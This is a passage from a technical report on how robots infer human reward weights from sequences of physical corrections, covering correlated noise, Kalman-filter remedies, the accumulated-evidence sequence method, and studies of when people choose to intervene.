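Giving up replanning would be a poor remedy, because replanning carries a correction at one laptop over to the next. Losey and colleagues replan after each update, and in their second user study people had to undo some of what the robot had learned. Twelve participants corrected an arm that carried a cup too high and, in one of the two tasks, also held it at the wrong angle. When the robot updated every weight after each push, participants moved weights in the wrong direction significantly more often than when it updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. They also reported more need to undo what the robot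 had learned. A push made to undo the effect of an earlier push is not independent evidence, because it depends directly on that earlier push.

Updating one weight at a time helped most when both features needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, it left the robot with a worse value for the height, and it did not significantly change how long or how hard people pushed. It would not resolve the two-arm example either, because each push changes the distance and the gap by the same amount.

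### Ten readings worth fewer than two

The other fault appears even when every push is an improvement. A robot reads its force sensors many times during one long push. If the person is steering five centimetres too far to the left, all of those readings probably share that error. Averaging them removes the jitter but not the error.

Suppose there are n readings, each with error variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

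(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of n independent readings would have variance σ²/n, so these n readings are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which statisticians call the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.5, ten readings are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.98, and the effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2, however many readings there are.

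If the one-weight Kalman filter from earlier, with a starting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, receives ten readings from the same push, it counts all ten as separate evidence because it assumes their errors are independent.

| | Filter that assumes independence | Filter that allows for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance after ten readings | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| Typical error according to the filter | 0.16 | 0.35 |
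| Actual typical error | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Gain for the next, separate push | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The two estimates are almost equally accurate, but the first filter underestimates its error by more than half. This matters at the next push, when the person lets go, sees that the arm is still wrong and pushes again with a new error. The overconfident robot moves its estimate only 9 per cent of the way towards the new correction, when 33 per cent would be right, so it seems unresponsive to the person.

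Overconfidence also undermines the cautious planning that the covariance was meant to support. If the robot estimates the weight on crossing the table at 0.2 and assumes a typical error of 0.16, the worst-case weight is 0.04 and the robot crosses. With a typical error of 0.35, the worst-case weight is −0.15 and the robot goes around.

Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Kalman Filtering with Gaussian Processes Measurement Noise*, show the same thing in a simulation of a single unknown value. When neighbouring errors were correlated, the standard filter followed the readings too closely and its stated uncertainty was too small. Their own filter also uses recent readings when it predicts the next one. Using two readings at a time improved the estimate markedly, and with five it was almost optimal.

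Readings can also share an error because they come from the same scene. When Ngui and colleagues ran a test with a cup beside a laptop, giving the networks more examples of arm movement did not help because each example contained the same ambiguity.

A designer can also create this problem by splitting one correction into many pieces. One of Wang and Fitzgerald's methods matches the corrected path with the path it replaced at 30 points and treats each point as a separate comparison. If every comparison favoured one goal over another by 2 to 1, multiplying them would give odds of about a billion to one from a single correction. When Wang and Fitzgerald score possible goals, they average the logarithms of the probabilities instead of adding them, so the 30 comparisons in effect count as one and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

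The pieces of a correction are still useful for training. With a neural network as the value function, 30 comparisons per correction gave much better guesses about the goal than one comparison of whole paths. But adding comparisons that follow from the others did not help in another method, where Wang and Fitzgerald assume that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in. Under that assumption, the comparisons between neighbouring moments already determine the order of every other pair. The error in the inferred goal was 0.16 with neighbouring pairs and 0.22 with all pairs, a difference within the margin of error.

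### Standard remedies for correlated noise

Engineers who track vehicles and aircraft have dealt with correlated errors for decades. *Towards Consistent Batch State Estimation Using a Time-Correlated Measurement Noise Model* (Yoon and Barfoot, 2023) reviews the main remedies, and each can be applied to pushes, though imperfectly.

The simplest fix is to inflate the noise variance. In the example, multiplying 0.25 by 5.5 gives exactly the right variance after ten readings, but the designer has to know the correlation and the length of the push in advance. The robot also learns too slowly at the start, because its gain for the first reading falls from 0.8 to 0.42 even though there are no earlier readings for it to be correlated with. If the person lets go after a short tap, the robot has given good evidence too little weight.

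Covariance intersection combines two estimates without becoming overconfident, even when the correlation between their errors is unknown. For a single weight, the combined variance is never smaller than that of the more precise estimate, so a second, equally precise reading adds no confidence. That is reasonable within one push, but across separate pushes it discards useful information. Yoon and Barfoot note that the method tends to be more conservative than its users want.

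Another remedy is to estimate the error along with everything else. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) gives the usual form, in which each error v is a fraction of the last one plus something new:

v(k) = ρv(k−1) + e(k)

The new part of the error, e, is independent from one reading to the next. The filter adds v, how far off the person's hand currently is, to its list of unknowns, so the robot would estimate v along with the reward weights. Kurtz and Lin trace this technique, called state augmentation, to Bryson and Henrikson in 1968. It can cause numerical problems because the filter's equation for a reading no longer has its own noise term.

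Differencing removes the shared part of the error instead of estimating it. The robot subtracts ρ times the previous reading from the current one, which leaves only the new part of the error but also removes part of the signal. With ρ at 0.5 and constant reward weights, half the signal and three quarters of the error variance remain, so each differenced reading is worth a third of an independent one. Ten readings are then worth 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4 independent ones.

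That is more than the 1.8 found earlier because in this model the correlation fades with time, from 0.5 between neighbouring readings to 0.25 between readings two steps apart, and so on. In the earlier example it was 0.5 between any two readings. A designer therefore needs to know how strongly a person's neighbouring errors are correlated and how quickly that correlation fades. If someone misjudges where the laptop is, their error may last until they let go.

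These quantities can be learned from data, but the data are easier to get for a vehicle than for a person's preferences. Yoon and Barfoot recorded about 12,000 time steps from a wheeled robot with a laser rangefinder and measured its true position with motion capture. Knowing the true errors, they could fit the correlations, which improved both the position estimates and the match between stated and actual uncertainty. No instrument measures a person's true reward weights. An experimenter can assign a preference and record how people push for it, as the user studies do, but the errors may differ when people push for something they want themselves.

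*An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) presents a filter that does not need true values. The filter adjusts its model of the correlation as it runs, until its prediction errors no longer show a pattern over time. It was designed for noise in how the unknown quantity changes, not noise in the readings. Filters of this kind also need a long stream of data, but someone correcting a robot may push only three times.

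These remedies all correct the weight that the robot gives to repeated errors. They would not help with the bag of groceries, because the push on arm 1 was not an error.

### When independence does no harm

If one push is enough to make the correction, the robot has no series to misread. It can still count a long push too many times, but it will not mistake part of the person's plan for the whole. Many experiments on learning from pushes are close to this case. In the first user study by Losey and colleagues, each task had a single wrong weight, and any push in the right direction improved the path by itself.

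A longer series is also safe for the additive update if each push is an improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a guarantee for this update that doesn't assume independent corrections or any probability model. The robot always proposes the path that its current weights score highest, so a correction never raises the score under those weights. As a result, the length of the weight vector grows at most with the square root of the number of corrections. Each correction also extends the vector in the direction of the true weights by the reward that the person gained. If people kept gaining at a steady rate, the vector would eventually extend further in that direction than its whole length, which is impossible. The gains must therefore shrink, and if each correction closes a fixed share of the gap to the best path, the gap must shrink too.

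This is the strongest argument for keeping the simple update, and it also shows where the bag of groceries causes trouble. Under hypothesis A, the push on arm 1 lowers the person's reward from −2 to −3. If the guarantee requires each correction to close half of the gap to the best result, this push should have raised the reward by 1. It lowered it by 1 instead, which adds 2 to the penalty term in the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove a version in which corrections only have to improve the result on average. That version covers clumsiness, but a person with one free hand always lowers the reward on purpose with the first push.

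The proof also requires the robot to replan, because otherwise its path would not be the one that scores highest under its weights. A designer therefore can't have both this guarantee and the cancellation that comes from keeping each corrected path.

In their study of search engines, Shivaswamy and Joachims applied the update once per question instead of once per action. Students typed an average of 2.2 queries and clicked on an average of 1.8 results per question. The researchers grouped the queries for each question by hand, then moved all the clicked results to the top of the first ranking to make one improved ranking. A robot could similarly group pushes if it could tell where one intention ends and the next begins.

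Correlated errors matter less when a robot keeps only a best estimate. In the ten-reading example, ignoring the correlation raised the typical error only from 0.35 to 0.36. The filter that Losey and O'Malley tested also coped with a simulated person whose corrections always fell short, an error that repeats from one correction to the next. A designer who never uses the covariance to choose questions or plan cautiously can tolerate a good deal of false confidence, as long as it doesn't make the robot slow to respond to the next push.

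### Learning only from the final path

If single pushes mislead the robot, it could ignore them and compare its original path with the path after the person's last correction. This comparison would exclude side effects that people create and then repair.

This works well in the two-arm example. Two steps can leave the arms in six arrangements. With β at 1, the chance of ending with both arms at the goal is 0.81 under A and 0.47 under B, so the robot assigns A a probability of 63 per cent after one bag. After five bags, it assigns A 94 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the robot that scored each push separately.

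A robot using the additive update learns less from the same two paths. When it keeps each corrected path, what it learns is already the difference between the last path and the first, so it learns from the final path without having to wait for it. But the gap is zero in both paths, so the gap weight doesn't change. The probabilistic robot learns about the gap by considering results that the person could have left but didn't, such as one arm at the goal and the other short of it.

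*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* argues against using only the final path, partly because the robot would have to wait until the corrections are over, so it could not improve during the task in which the person is correcting it.

The final path may also fail to show what the person wanted. Someone who can hold only one arm at a time may get the distance from an obstacle right along one stretch and the shape of the bag right along another, but never both at once. A robot that treated this path as what the person wanted would learn a compromise the person did not choose. This is less of a problem when one person corrects one robot and can fix everything before the end.

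The final path also leaves out the order of the pushes, which can be the best evidence available. Suppose the person moves the two arms with four half-unit pushes. Someone who cares about the bag might alternate between the arms, so that the gap never exceeds half a unit. Someone who doesn't care might finish with arm 1 before touching arm 2, and the gap would reach a full unit. Both series take the same number of pushes and end with both arms at the goal, so a robot that sees only the final path must draw the same conclusion from each.

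The robot also misses changes of mind. Suppose the person moves the cup further from the laptop, decides the detour is too long and moves it back. The final path is the same as the first, so the robot learns nothing, even though the person tried the alternative and rejected it.

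## How can a robot learn from the whole series of pushes, and how much does it help?

A robot can keep track of the order of the pushes, and any change of mind, if it scores every path the person creates as well as the last one. Li, Canberk, Losey and Sadigh propose such a score in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. They assume that someone who makes several corrections cares about each path the robot follows between them and tries not to push more than necessary. For example, a person who cares about their groceries won't crush the bag halfway through, even to save a push.

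### A score for the series

The robot bends its original path with the first push, bends the result with the second push, and so on:

ξ_h(1) = ξ_r + μA⁻¹u_h(1)

ξ_h(t) = ξ_h(t−1) + μA⁻¹u_h(t)

This is the bend from the start of the report, except that each push now starts from the path produced by the previous push. After one push on each arm, the second path contains both changes.

Li and colleagues then give the series a score, which they call its accumulated evidence, under each possible set of reward weights:

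D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−t) R(ξ_h(t); θ) − λ Σ ‖u_h(t)‖²

The first sum adds up the rewards of the successive paths over the K pushes so far, and the second adds up the squared forces of those pushes. The constant λ sets how much effort counts. The decay δ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of earlier paths. When δ is 1, all the paths count equally, and when it is 0, only the latest one counts. Even then, the early pushes affect what the robot learns, because their bends are still part of the latest path.

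The probability of the series is proportional to exp(D), so this is the noisily rational model again, applied to a whole series of pushes.

### Where the dependence comes from

D is a sum with one term per push, so exp(D) is a product with one factor per push, which has the same form as the independence formula. The pushes still depend on each other because each path builds on the one before and the normaliser sums over whole series of pushes instead of single pushes.

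The example of the two arms and the bag shows how much the normaliser matters. The person pushes arm 1 and then arm 2, and cares about the bag's shape under hypothesis A but not under B. Three choices at each step give nine possible series. The table leaves out decay and effort.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the series, exp(D) | 0.050 | 0.368 |
| Normaliser for separate pushes | 0.247 | 1.309 |
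| Normaliser for whole series | 0.137 | 1.224 |
| Probability, separate pushes | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Probability, whole series | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Both methods use the same scores and differ only in their normalisers. The independent learner multiplies the total for the first step by the total for the second, as though every first choice left the person with equally good options afterwards. Under A, doing nothing at the first step earns a reward of −2, while pushing arm 1 earns −3. But someone who does nothing can no longer get both arms to the goal in the remaining step, so their best score over the two steps is −4, compared with −3 for someone who pushes both arms. The normaliser for whole series reflects this difference, so opening the gap counts less heavily against A.

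If A and B start equally likely, the probability of A rises to 55 per cent after the two pushes and to 72 per cent after five bags. The independent learner gave A 42 and 16 per cent, respectively.

After the first push, however, both methods give A a probability of 33 per cent. The sequence method compares that push only with other single pushes, because the robot can't tell that another is coming. If the robot knew a second push was coming, it would give A a probability of 46 per cent. A robot that replans after every push can therefore act on a mistaken belief until the person finishes the correction.

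In this example, the robot that uses only the final path does even better, because the temporary gap does not appear in that path. The sequence method still treats the gap as some evidence against A.

The sequence method has the advantage when the order of the pushes matters, as in the earlier case of four half-unit pushes that lead to the same final path. Under A, D is −5 if the person alternates between the arms and −7 if they finish with arm 1 first. Under B, D is −3 for both orders. When the robot counts all 81 four-step series, it gives A a probability of 66 per cent after alternating pushes and 21 per cent after the other order.

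### The best series the person could have given

Nine series are easy to add up, but a real arm allows far too many. Li and colleagues use Laplace's approximation and keep only the height of the peak, so the sum over all series becomes the score of the best one:

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

D*(θ) is the highest score a person with weights θ could have reached with the same number of pushes. The probability now depends only on how far the person fell short of that score. A shortfall of 1 gives a value of 0.37, and a shortfall of 2 gives 0.14.

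The decay gives later pushes more weight than earlier ones. In the example of the person who pushes the cup into a detour and then pushes it back, they prefer the detour by 1 under one hypothesis and the straight route by 1 under the other. Without decay, and ignoring effort, they fall short by 1 under both hypotheses, because one of their two paths was wrong either way, so the robot learns nothing. With δ at 0.5, the first path counts half as much as the second. The shortfall is then 1 if they prefer the detour and 0.5 if they prefer the straight route, so the robot infers a 62 per cent probability that they prefer the straight route.

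To find D*, the robot has to work out the best times and forces for the pushes. Five pushes can fall within 100 moments in about 75 million ways, so the algorithm draws a set of times at random. Because the forces vary continuously, it can then improve them step by step for those times by following the slope of D. It repeats this for other random sets of times and keeps the highest score.

The search is slow, but it needs only the robot's original plan, the weights, the number of pushes and the two constants, so the robot can run it before the task for each candidate θ and store the results. While the person is pushing, the robot only has to compute D for the series it has received, which is quick. It then looks up D*, updates its belief and plans a new path.

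In the example with the bag, the shortcut leaves the robot undecided. Pushing one arm and then the other is the best possible series under both hypotheses, so both get a value of 1.

| How the robot scores the pushes | A after the first push | A after both | A after five bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each push separately | 33% | 42% | 16% |
| Whole series, all alternatives counted | 33% | 55% | 72% |
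| Whole series, best alternative only | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Final path only | – | 63% | 94% |

The full sum favours A because someone who doesn't care about the bag has several other series that are nearly as good, such as leaving one arm behind. Someone who does care has few, so they are more likely to tidy up both arms. The best series alone doesn't reflect how many others come close, so a robot that uses it as the normaliser avoids the wrong conclusion about the bag without reaching the right one. The robot can still rule out weights under which the pushes were a poor choice, such as weights that favour a different goal.

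A random search can also miss the best series. If the stored D* for one set of weights is too low by 0.7, the robot gives those weights twice the probability it should. These errors would not cancel out, because the search is probably harder for some weights than for others.

Replanning causes another difficulty. The robot keeps adding bends to its original plan, and the stored values of D* also refer to that plan, but the person is watching a robot that has already changed course. If the robot brings both arms to the goal by itself after the push on arm 1, the series ends with the gap still open, and A stays at 33 per cent. If the person pushes again, the robot adds the bend to a path it is no longer following. Rebuilding the series from each new plan would fix this, but then the robot could no longer use values stored in advance.

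### Two experiments

Li and colleagues compared inferring the weights from each push separately, from the final path, and from the whole series. They assigned the weights by telling participants which features mattered most and showing them the robot's ideal path. They then measured how often each method picked out the assigned weights from a short list of candidates.

In the first experiment, 15 people used the arrow keys to correct simulated robots in a web browser. The robots were heading for the wrong goal, and participants had to redirect them while keeping them out of a danger zone. Some runs had one robot, and others had two that were supposed to stay a constant distance apart. Participants could select and correct only one robot at a time.

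The sequence method was the most accurate in both versions. Learning from the final path was about as accurate with one robot but much less accurate with two, because people could no longer fix everything before the end.

In the second experiment, nine people pushed a pair of real Franka arms that were carrying a nearly full bag of groceries to a table. The arms were heading for the wrong one of two containers, and the robot was not set to avoid squeezing or stretching the bag. Each person gave five series of corrections, and the robot chose from three candidate sets of weights.

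| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series | 82.22% | 37 |
| Final path only | 53.33% | 24 |
| Each push separately | 31.11% | 14 |

The independent learner was about as accurate as guessing, which would have been right about 33 per cent of the time. With the sequence method, the assigned weights also stayed the most probable as the corrections came in, on average across participants.

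The paper reports no significance tests, but the differences look too large to be due to chance. It gives spreads of 22 points for the sequence method, 27 for separate pushes and 13 for the final path, which are consistent with standard deviations across the nine participants. If they are standard deviations, the sequence method's lead over each of the others is more than three times its standard error.

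### How far the results reach

The independent learner was almost certain to fail the bag task, because nobody could redirect the arms and keep the bag in shape with a single push. The task is a fair demonstration that the problem exists, but it is little evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use, which is unknown. The problem can also arise with one arm. If someone shoves a cup away from a laptop and tips it, then twists the gripper to level it, the two pushes only make sense together.

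The instructions also suited the method. Participants were told to make the robot behave as well as possible while keeping their effort low, which is close to what D assumes people do. Without them, someone at home may push harder than necessary or stop as soon as the result is tolerable.

Researchers who need a right answer to check against find it hard to avoid assigning people preferences. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, avoided this by letting people follow their own taste. Twenty-five participants designed signals for a small wheeled robot, choosing from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. Another 42 people then ranked signals, which let the researchers test what they had learned without knowing anyone's true weights. Researchers could test pushes in a similar way by asking people to rank paths after correcting the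 arms. Nobody seems to have tried this with the sequence method.

Three candidates are also very few. Picking the right one shows that the method can distinguish three sets of preferences chosen by the experimenters, but not that it can measure how much someone cares about each feature. A longer list would require much more preparation. Three candidates and up to ten pushes require 30 stored values, each found by a search. Four features with ten possible weights each would make 10,000 candidates and require 100,000 searches, which get harder as the number of pushes grows. The robot would have to repeat them all whenever it started from a different plan.

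The effort cost and the decay can also change the answer. In the bag example with all nine series counted, an effort cost of 1 for each push lowers the final probability of A from 55 to 48 per cent, because someone who cares about the bag then has more reason to leave both arms where they are. With no effort cost but a decay of 0.5, that probability rises to 59 per cent. A designer would have to set both constants for each task, since they depend on the scale of the rewards and the forces.

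It's also unclear which part of the method produced the gain. Compared with the independent learner, the sequence method builds its paths differently, uses a different normaliser and gives earlier paths less weight. This decay in weight might account for some of the gain on its own. If the independent learner gave the first of the two pushes half as much weight, it would put A at 50 per cent instead of 42. An independent learner with the same decay would have been a useful extra comparison.

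The method also does not account for errors that repeat from one push to the next, because its formula has no term for how similar the errors in two pushes are likely to be. If a robot treats ten sensor readings from one long shove as ten corrections, D counts nearly the same path ten times. Decay limits the effect, since with δ at 0.5 the weights on all the paths can never add up to more than 2, but the same limit applies to ten separate, well-considered pushes.

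The experiments measured only whether the robot identified the right weights, not whether people had to push less or found the robot easier to work with. Earlier studies of learning from pushes measured both.

### What came afterwards

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published replication of either experiment and no later method that builds directly on accumulated evidence. Ngui and colleagues leave the sequence method out of their brief review of learning from corrections, which covers the online update, the Kalman filter, the trained update rule and methods that combine several kinds of feedback. Researchers still mostly treat corrections one at a time, or pool them without modelling how they are connected.

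Mehta and Losey do the latter. Their robot keeps every correction and retrains its reward networks on the full set whenever a new one arrives. The training objective has a separate term for each correction, which rewards the networks for ranking the corrected path above the one it replaced. Remembering all the pushes therefore doesn't help, because the robot still judges each one by its immediate result and counts the push on arm 1 as a preference for stretching the bag. If the same kind of comparison is applied to the two hypotheses, A has a probability of 32 per cent after both pushes.

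Their simulations suggest that variety may help instead. Fifteen simulated people each gave the robot six pieces of feedback, and it learned significantly better from two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings than from six corrections. A demonstration of the whole task would show the bag keeping its shape from start to finish, which a single push cannot show.

A simpler way to use several pushes together is to average them, as Jin and colleagues do to guard against mistaken corrections. The person can make the corrections at different moments while the robot carries out one plan. The average of the two pushes on the bag moves both arms half a unit forward and opens no gap, so it improves the path under A even though the first push alone does not. The robot learns neither that the person cares about the bag nor the opposite. It has to keep its plan fixed until it has collected all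 the pushes that belong together, and averaging discards their order.

People can also explain a push as they make it. The robot of Abi Nader and colleagues still learns from each correction separately, but if someone said they were only moving the arm towards the basket, it would barely change the weight on the gap. In driving simulations, the error in the weights was lower after one correction with speech than after four without it. Fifteen people then taught a simulated car, and they got closer to the intended behaviour with a steering wheel and speech than with the wheel alone (p = 0.040).

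Speech may well be more practical for many tasks, since it requires no search over series of pushes. But it depends on people saying what they mean at the right moment, and it is slow. In the same researchers' pilot study with a robot arm, recording, transcribing and interpreting each remark took roughly three to six seconds, by which time someone pushing two arms in quick succession could have finished.

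*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film service, and whose early choices are less reliable than their later ones. It uses everything the person has done so far, and assumes either that their choices approach the noisily rational model over time or that their average regret shrinks towards zero. People correcting a robot may also become more reliable as they find out what a push does. This would give a designer a reason to give less weight to early corrections, whereas the 2021 method has only a constant to tune. But the paper covers a person's actions in general, and pushes on a moving arm would need their own model.

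In other recent work, Wang and Fitzgerald learn one value function from what the robot was doing before the person stepped in and another from the corrected path, then weight the two equally to infer the person's goal. This uses more of the history than the 2021 method, which doesn't use the robot's behavior between pushes, but it still treats each intervention as a separate episode.

There is some direct evidence that a robot's recent behaviour affects when people step in. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot through three tasks. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not someone stepped in, so it predicted interventions poorly. The robot's behaviour over the preceding moments predicted them better. This counts against models in which people react only to the current situation, although the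 history that mattered here was the robot's behaviour, not the person's own earlier corrections.

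## How do timing and the robot's own behaviour shape the next push?

The 2021 sequence method models how pushes depend on one another, but a push also depends on what the robot has done so far and what the person expects of it. Suppose an arm has carried coffee past a laptop nine times at a safe distance and drifts a little closer on the tenth trip. The person at the desk may let it pass because the earlier trips were fine, or may grab it at once because the drift is new. If the arm had clipped the laptop on three of the nine trips, the person might respond differently to the same drift. The reward weights and the robot's current plan are the same in both histories, so conditional independence fails even if the person pushes only once.

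### What the robot can learn when nobody pushes

The absence of a push is also evidence. In the first coffee example, a sideways push had a probability of 0.6 if the person cared about the laptop and 0.1 if they didn't. The probability of no push is therefore 0.4 if they care and 0.9 if they don't. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that they care, it should lower that to 0.31 after one trip without a push, and to 0.08 after three.

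The short update rule does not use the absence of a push as evidence. Without a push, the intended path equals the planned path, so the difference in features is zero and the weights do not change. This happens because the rule takes a shortcut, evaluating the normaliser at the robot's own path, which makes "no push" equally probable under every θ. In the earlier example, where moving the path by d adds θd to the reward and subtracts d² for effort, the exact model gives "no push" a probability proportional to exp(−θ²/4), so the absence of a push is evidence for a θ near zero.

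But not pushing is good evidence only if people reliably push when something is wrong. If someone who cares about the laptop fails to push on half of the bad trips, they push with a probability of 0.3 per trip, and three trips without a push lower the robot's probability that they care to only 0.32.

Quiet trips are also unlikely to be independent evidence, because one cause can explain all of them. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the person is reading their email and not watching at all, the probability that the person cares is 0.24 after three quiet trips and 0.29 after ten. It is higher after ten because such a long silence suggests that the person isn't watching. A robot that treated the ten trips as independent evidence would put the probability at 0.0003.

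People also hold back on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot and explained their choices afterwards. One participant gave the robot a set time to recover before stepping in, and novices tended to wait until it had clearly stopped or was making no progress. During that wait, the robot gets no correction, although the person already thinks it may be failing.

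### A model of the decision to step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put the person's expectations into the observation model. They assume that a person decides whether to step in before seeing the robot's next action, by comparing what they would do with what they think the robot will do:

P(step in | s) = Σ π_h(a | s) · F(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Here s is the current situation, and π_h(a | s) is the probability, under the noisily rational model, that the person would choose action a. Q is the total reward that an action leads to, and c is the effort of stepping in. E averages over the actions a_r that the person thinks the robot might take, which Korkmaz and Bıyık call the person's mental model of the robot. F is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half.

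Suppose the person's own action would be worth 2 and c is 0.5. If they expect the robot's next action to be worth 1, they step in with probability F(0.5), or 0.69. If the robot has done well all week and they expect 1.9, the probability falls to 0.34, even if the robot is about to do the same thing. If stepping in means getting up from a chair, so that c is 2, a person who expects 1 steps in with probability 0.16.

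The robot trains one neural network for the person's preferred actions and another for their mental model, because both are unknown. It trains on data from every moment of the task, whether or not the person intervened. Under the noisily rational model, the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities, so the robot can learn how to act without inferring a reward.

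In a test on a real arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a hole, the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time after four rounds of training with three attempts each, while the methods it was compared with barely improved. Ten people then supervised the arm and stepped in about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The formula predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted no intervention. The simulations are weaker evidence about people, because the simulated supervisors stepped in according to the formula itself. In the tests with the real arm, people took over with a game controller rather than by pushing the arm.

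Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current situation, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that the person's mental model is accurate. To help make it accurate, they showed participants three of the robot's attempts beforehand, but someone who has just unpacked a robot hasn't seen any.

### Competent and incompetent robots

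In their 2025 experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a robot's record changes how people correct it. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a block into the hole of the matching colour. For half the people, the arm was incompetent and headed for the right hole on 25 per cent of attempts. For the other half, it was competent and did so on 75 per cent. The arm also moved in one of three ways: directly, in an exaggerated curve that revealed its target early (which roboticists call legible motion), or misleadingly towards other holes first. Ten people saw each of the six combinations of competence and movement.

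The researchers reported that people corrected the competent arm sooner and missed fewer of its failures. They had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust that arm.

| | Incompetent arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Time before the correction, direct motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
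| Time before the correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Path still to go, direct motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path still to go, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

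However, the first row of the table doesn't fit the paper's counts. Thirty people made 1,920 attempts with the incompetent arm, of which 1,440 were headed for failure and 480 for success. The paper lists 1,411 corrections for these groups. If people needlessly corrected 2.0 per cent of the successes, about 10 of the corrections were needless and the other 1,401 were to failures. People then missed about 39 failures, or 2.7 per cent. A miss rate of 11.3 per cent would also mean that about 26 per cent of the attempts people left alone were failures, but the paper puts that share at 4.1 per cent.

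The most likely explanation is that the labels for the two arms were swapped in the analysis of missed corrections. If people missed 2.8 per cent of the incompetent arm's failures and 11.3 per cent of the competent arm's, the expected number of corrections for the incompetent arm is 1,409, almost exactly the number listed. For the competent arm it is 568, which is closer to the 539 listed than the 608 implied by the published figures. The shares of failures among the attempts that people didn't correct also fit if their labels were swapped too.

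This would reverse one of the main findings. People would have been more likely to withhold a needed correction from the *competent* arm, as the researchers first predicted and as the formula in *MILE* implies. The finding about needless corrections still holds. The competent arm was headed for failure on 480 attempts and people corrected it 539 times, so at least 59 corrections were needless. The rate of needless corrections varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 points around a mean of 9.8, so a few very strict supervisors may account for much of it.

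Whichever labels are right, silence was fairly strong evidence in this experiment. People were between 8 and 35 times as likely to leave an attempt alone if it was headed for success as if it was headed for failure. But it is easy to see whether a red block is going into a red hole. Silence may be weaker evidence when the fault is a matter of degree, such as moving too close to a laptop, because people probably let many small faults of that kind pass.

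The timing results also need care, because the competent arm was on its way to the right hole when people needlessly corrected it. Those cases lower the average fault at which people seemed to step in, even if nobody became stricter about real failures. The timing tests also treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person gave about 32 of them, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. By the formula for effective sample size, a correlation of just 0.1 between corrections from the same person would make the full set equivalent to about 470 independent corrections. The missed and needless rates don't have this problem, since each person contributed a single rate.

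The robot's behaviour may also affect the weak link between effort and precision described earlier. The highest of the six correlations, 0.18, came from the group whose incompetent arm moved directly, and the lowest, 0.01, from the group whose incompetent arm moved legibly. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0075 for that difference, but a standard adjustment for the eleven comparisons in the same table raises the p-value to about 0.08, so the difference may be due to chance.

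### What the moment of a push reveals

Most people in these experiments waited until late in the arm's motion to correct it. In the larger set of 3,585 corrections by 120 people, collected over 7,435 attempts, 6.5 per cent came before the arm had covered 70 per cent of its path, and about three quarters came in the last tenth.

The February 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues found that a neural network given seven measures of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than one given only the noisily rational model's measure of optimality. This shows that people respond to more than the length of the path. Both networks received the whole sequence of moments up to the present, so comparing them doesn't show whether people respond to the past as well as the present. Removing the distance to the goal, one of the seven measures, mostly improved the network's predictions.

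A model of this kind can also be run backwards. If the robot knows how likely a person is to step in at each moment under each possible goal, the moment at which they do step in is evidence about the goal:

P(goal | moment, start of push) ∝ P(moment | goal)^0.8 · P(start of push | goal)^0.2

The start of the push means its initial velocity and the place where the person takes hold. The exponents set how much each kind of evidence counts, and the researchers chose them by trying several values.

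Suppose the arm is heading straight for the green hole when someone takes hold of it, and the start of the push fits the red and green holes equally well. A person who wanted green would have little reason to interrupt, so the probability of intervening at that moment is 0.02 if the goal is green and 0.10 if it is red. The ratio of these probabilities, 5, is raised to the power 0.8 to give 3.6, so the robot gives red a probability of 78 per cent at the start of the push.

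This explains the earlier finding that timing helped with the start of a push but not with its end, where the release point already revealed the goal. In the latest corrections, people took hold of the gripper when it was already close to the holes, so there was also little left to infer.

### Comparing before and after

In November 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald asked what a robot can learn from the motion leading up to a correction. All 876 of their corrections came in the first nine tenths of the path. A neural network learned a value for each moment from comparisons between better and worse behaviour.

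For the motion after the intervention, they used the two comparisons described earlier, one of whole paths and one point by point. For the motion before it, they tried the earlier assumption that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse until the person steps in, and a second assumption that it looks better at first, peaks and then looks worse.

| Comparisons used for training | Error in the inferred goal | Error in the forecast of when the person steps in |
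|---|---|---|
| After: whole path | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After: point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

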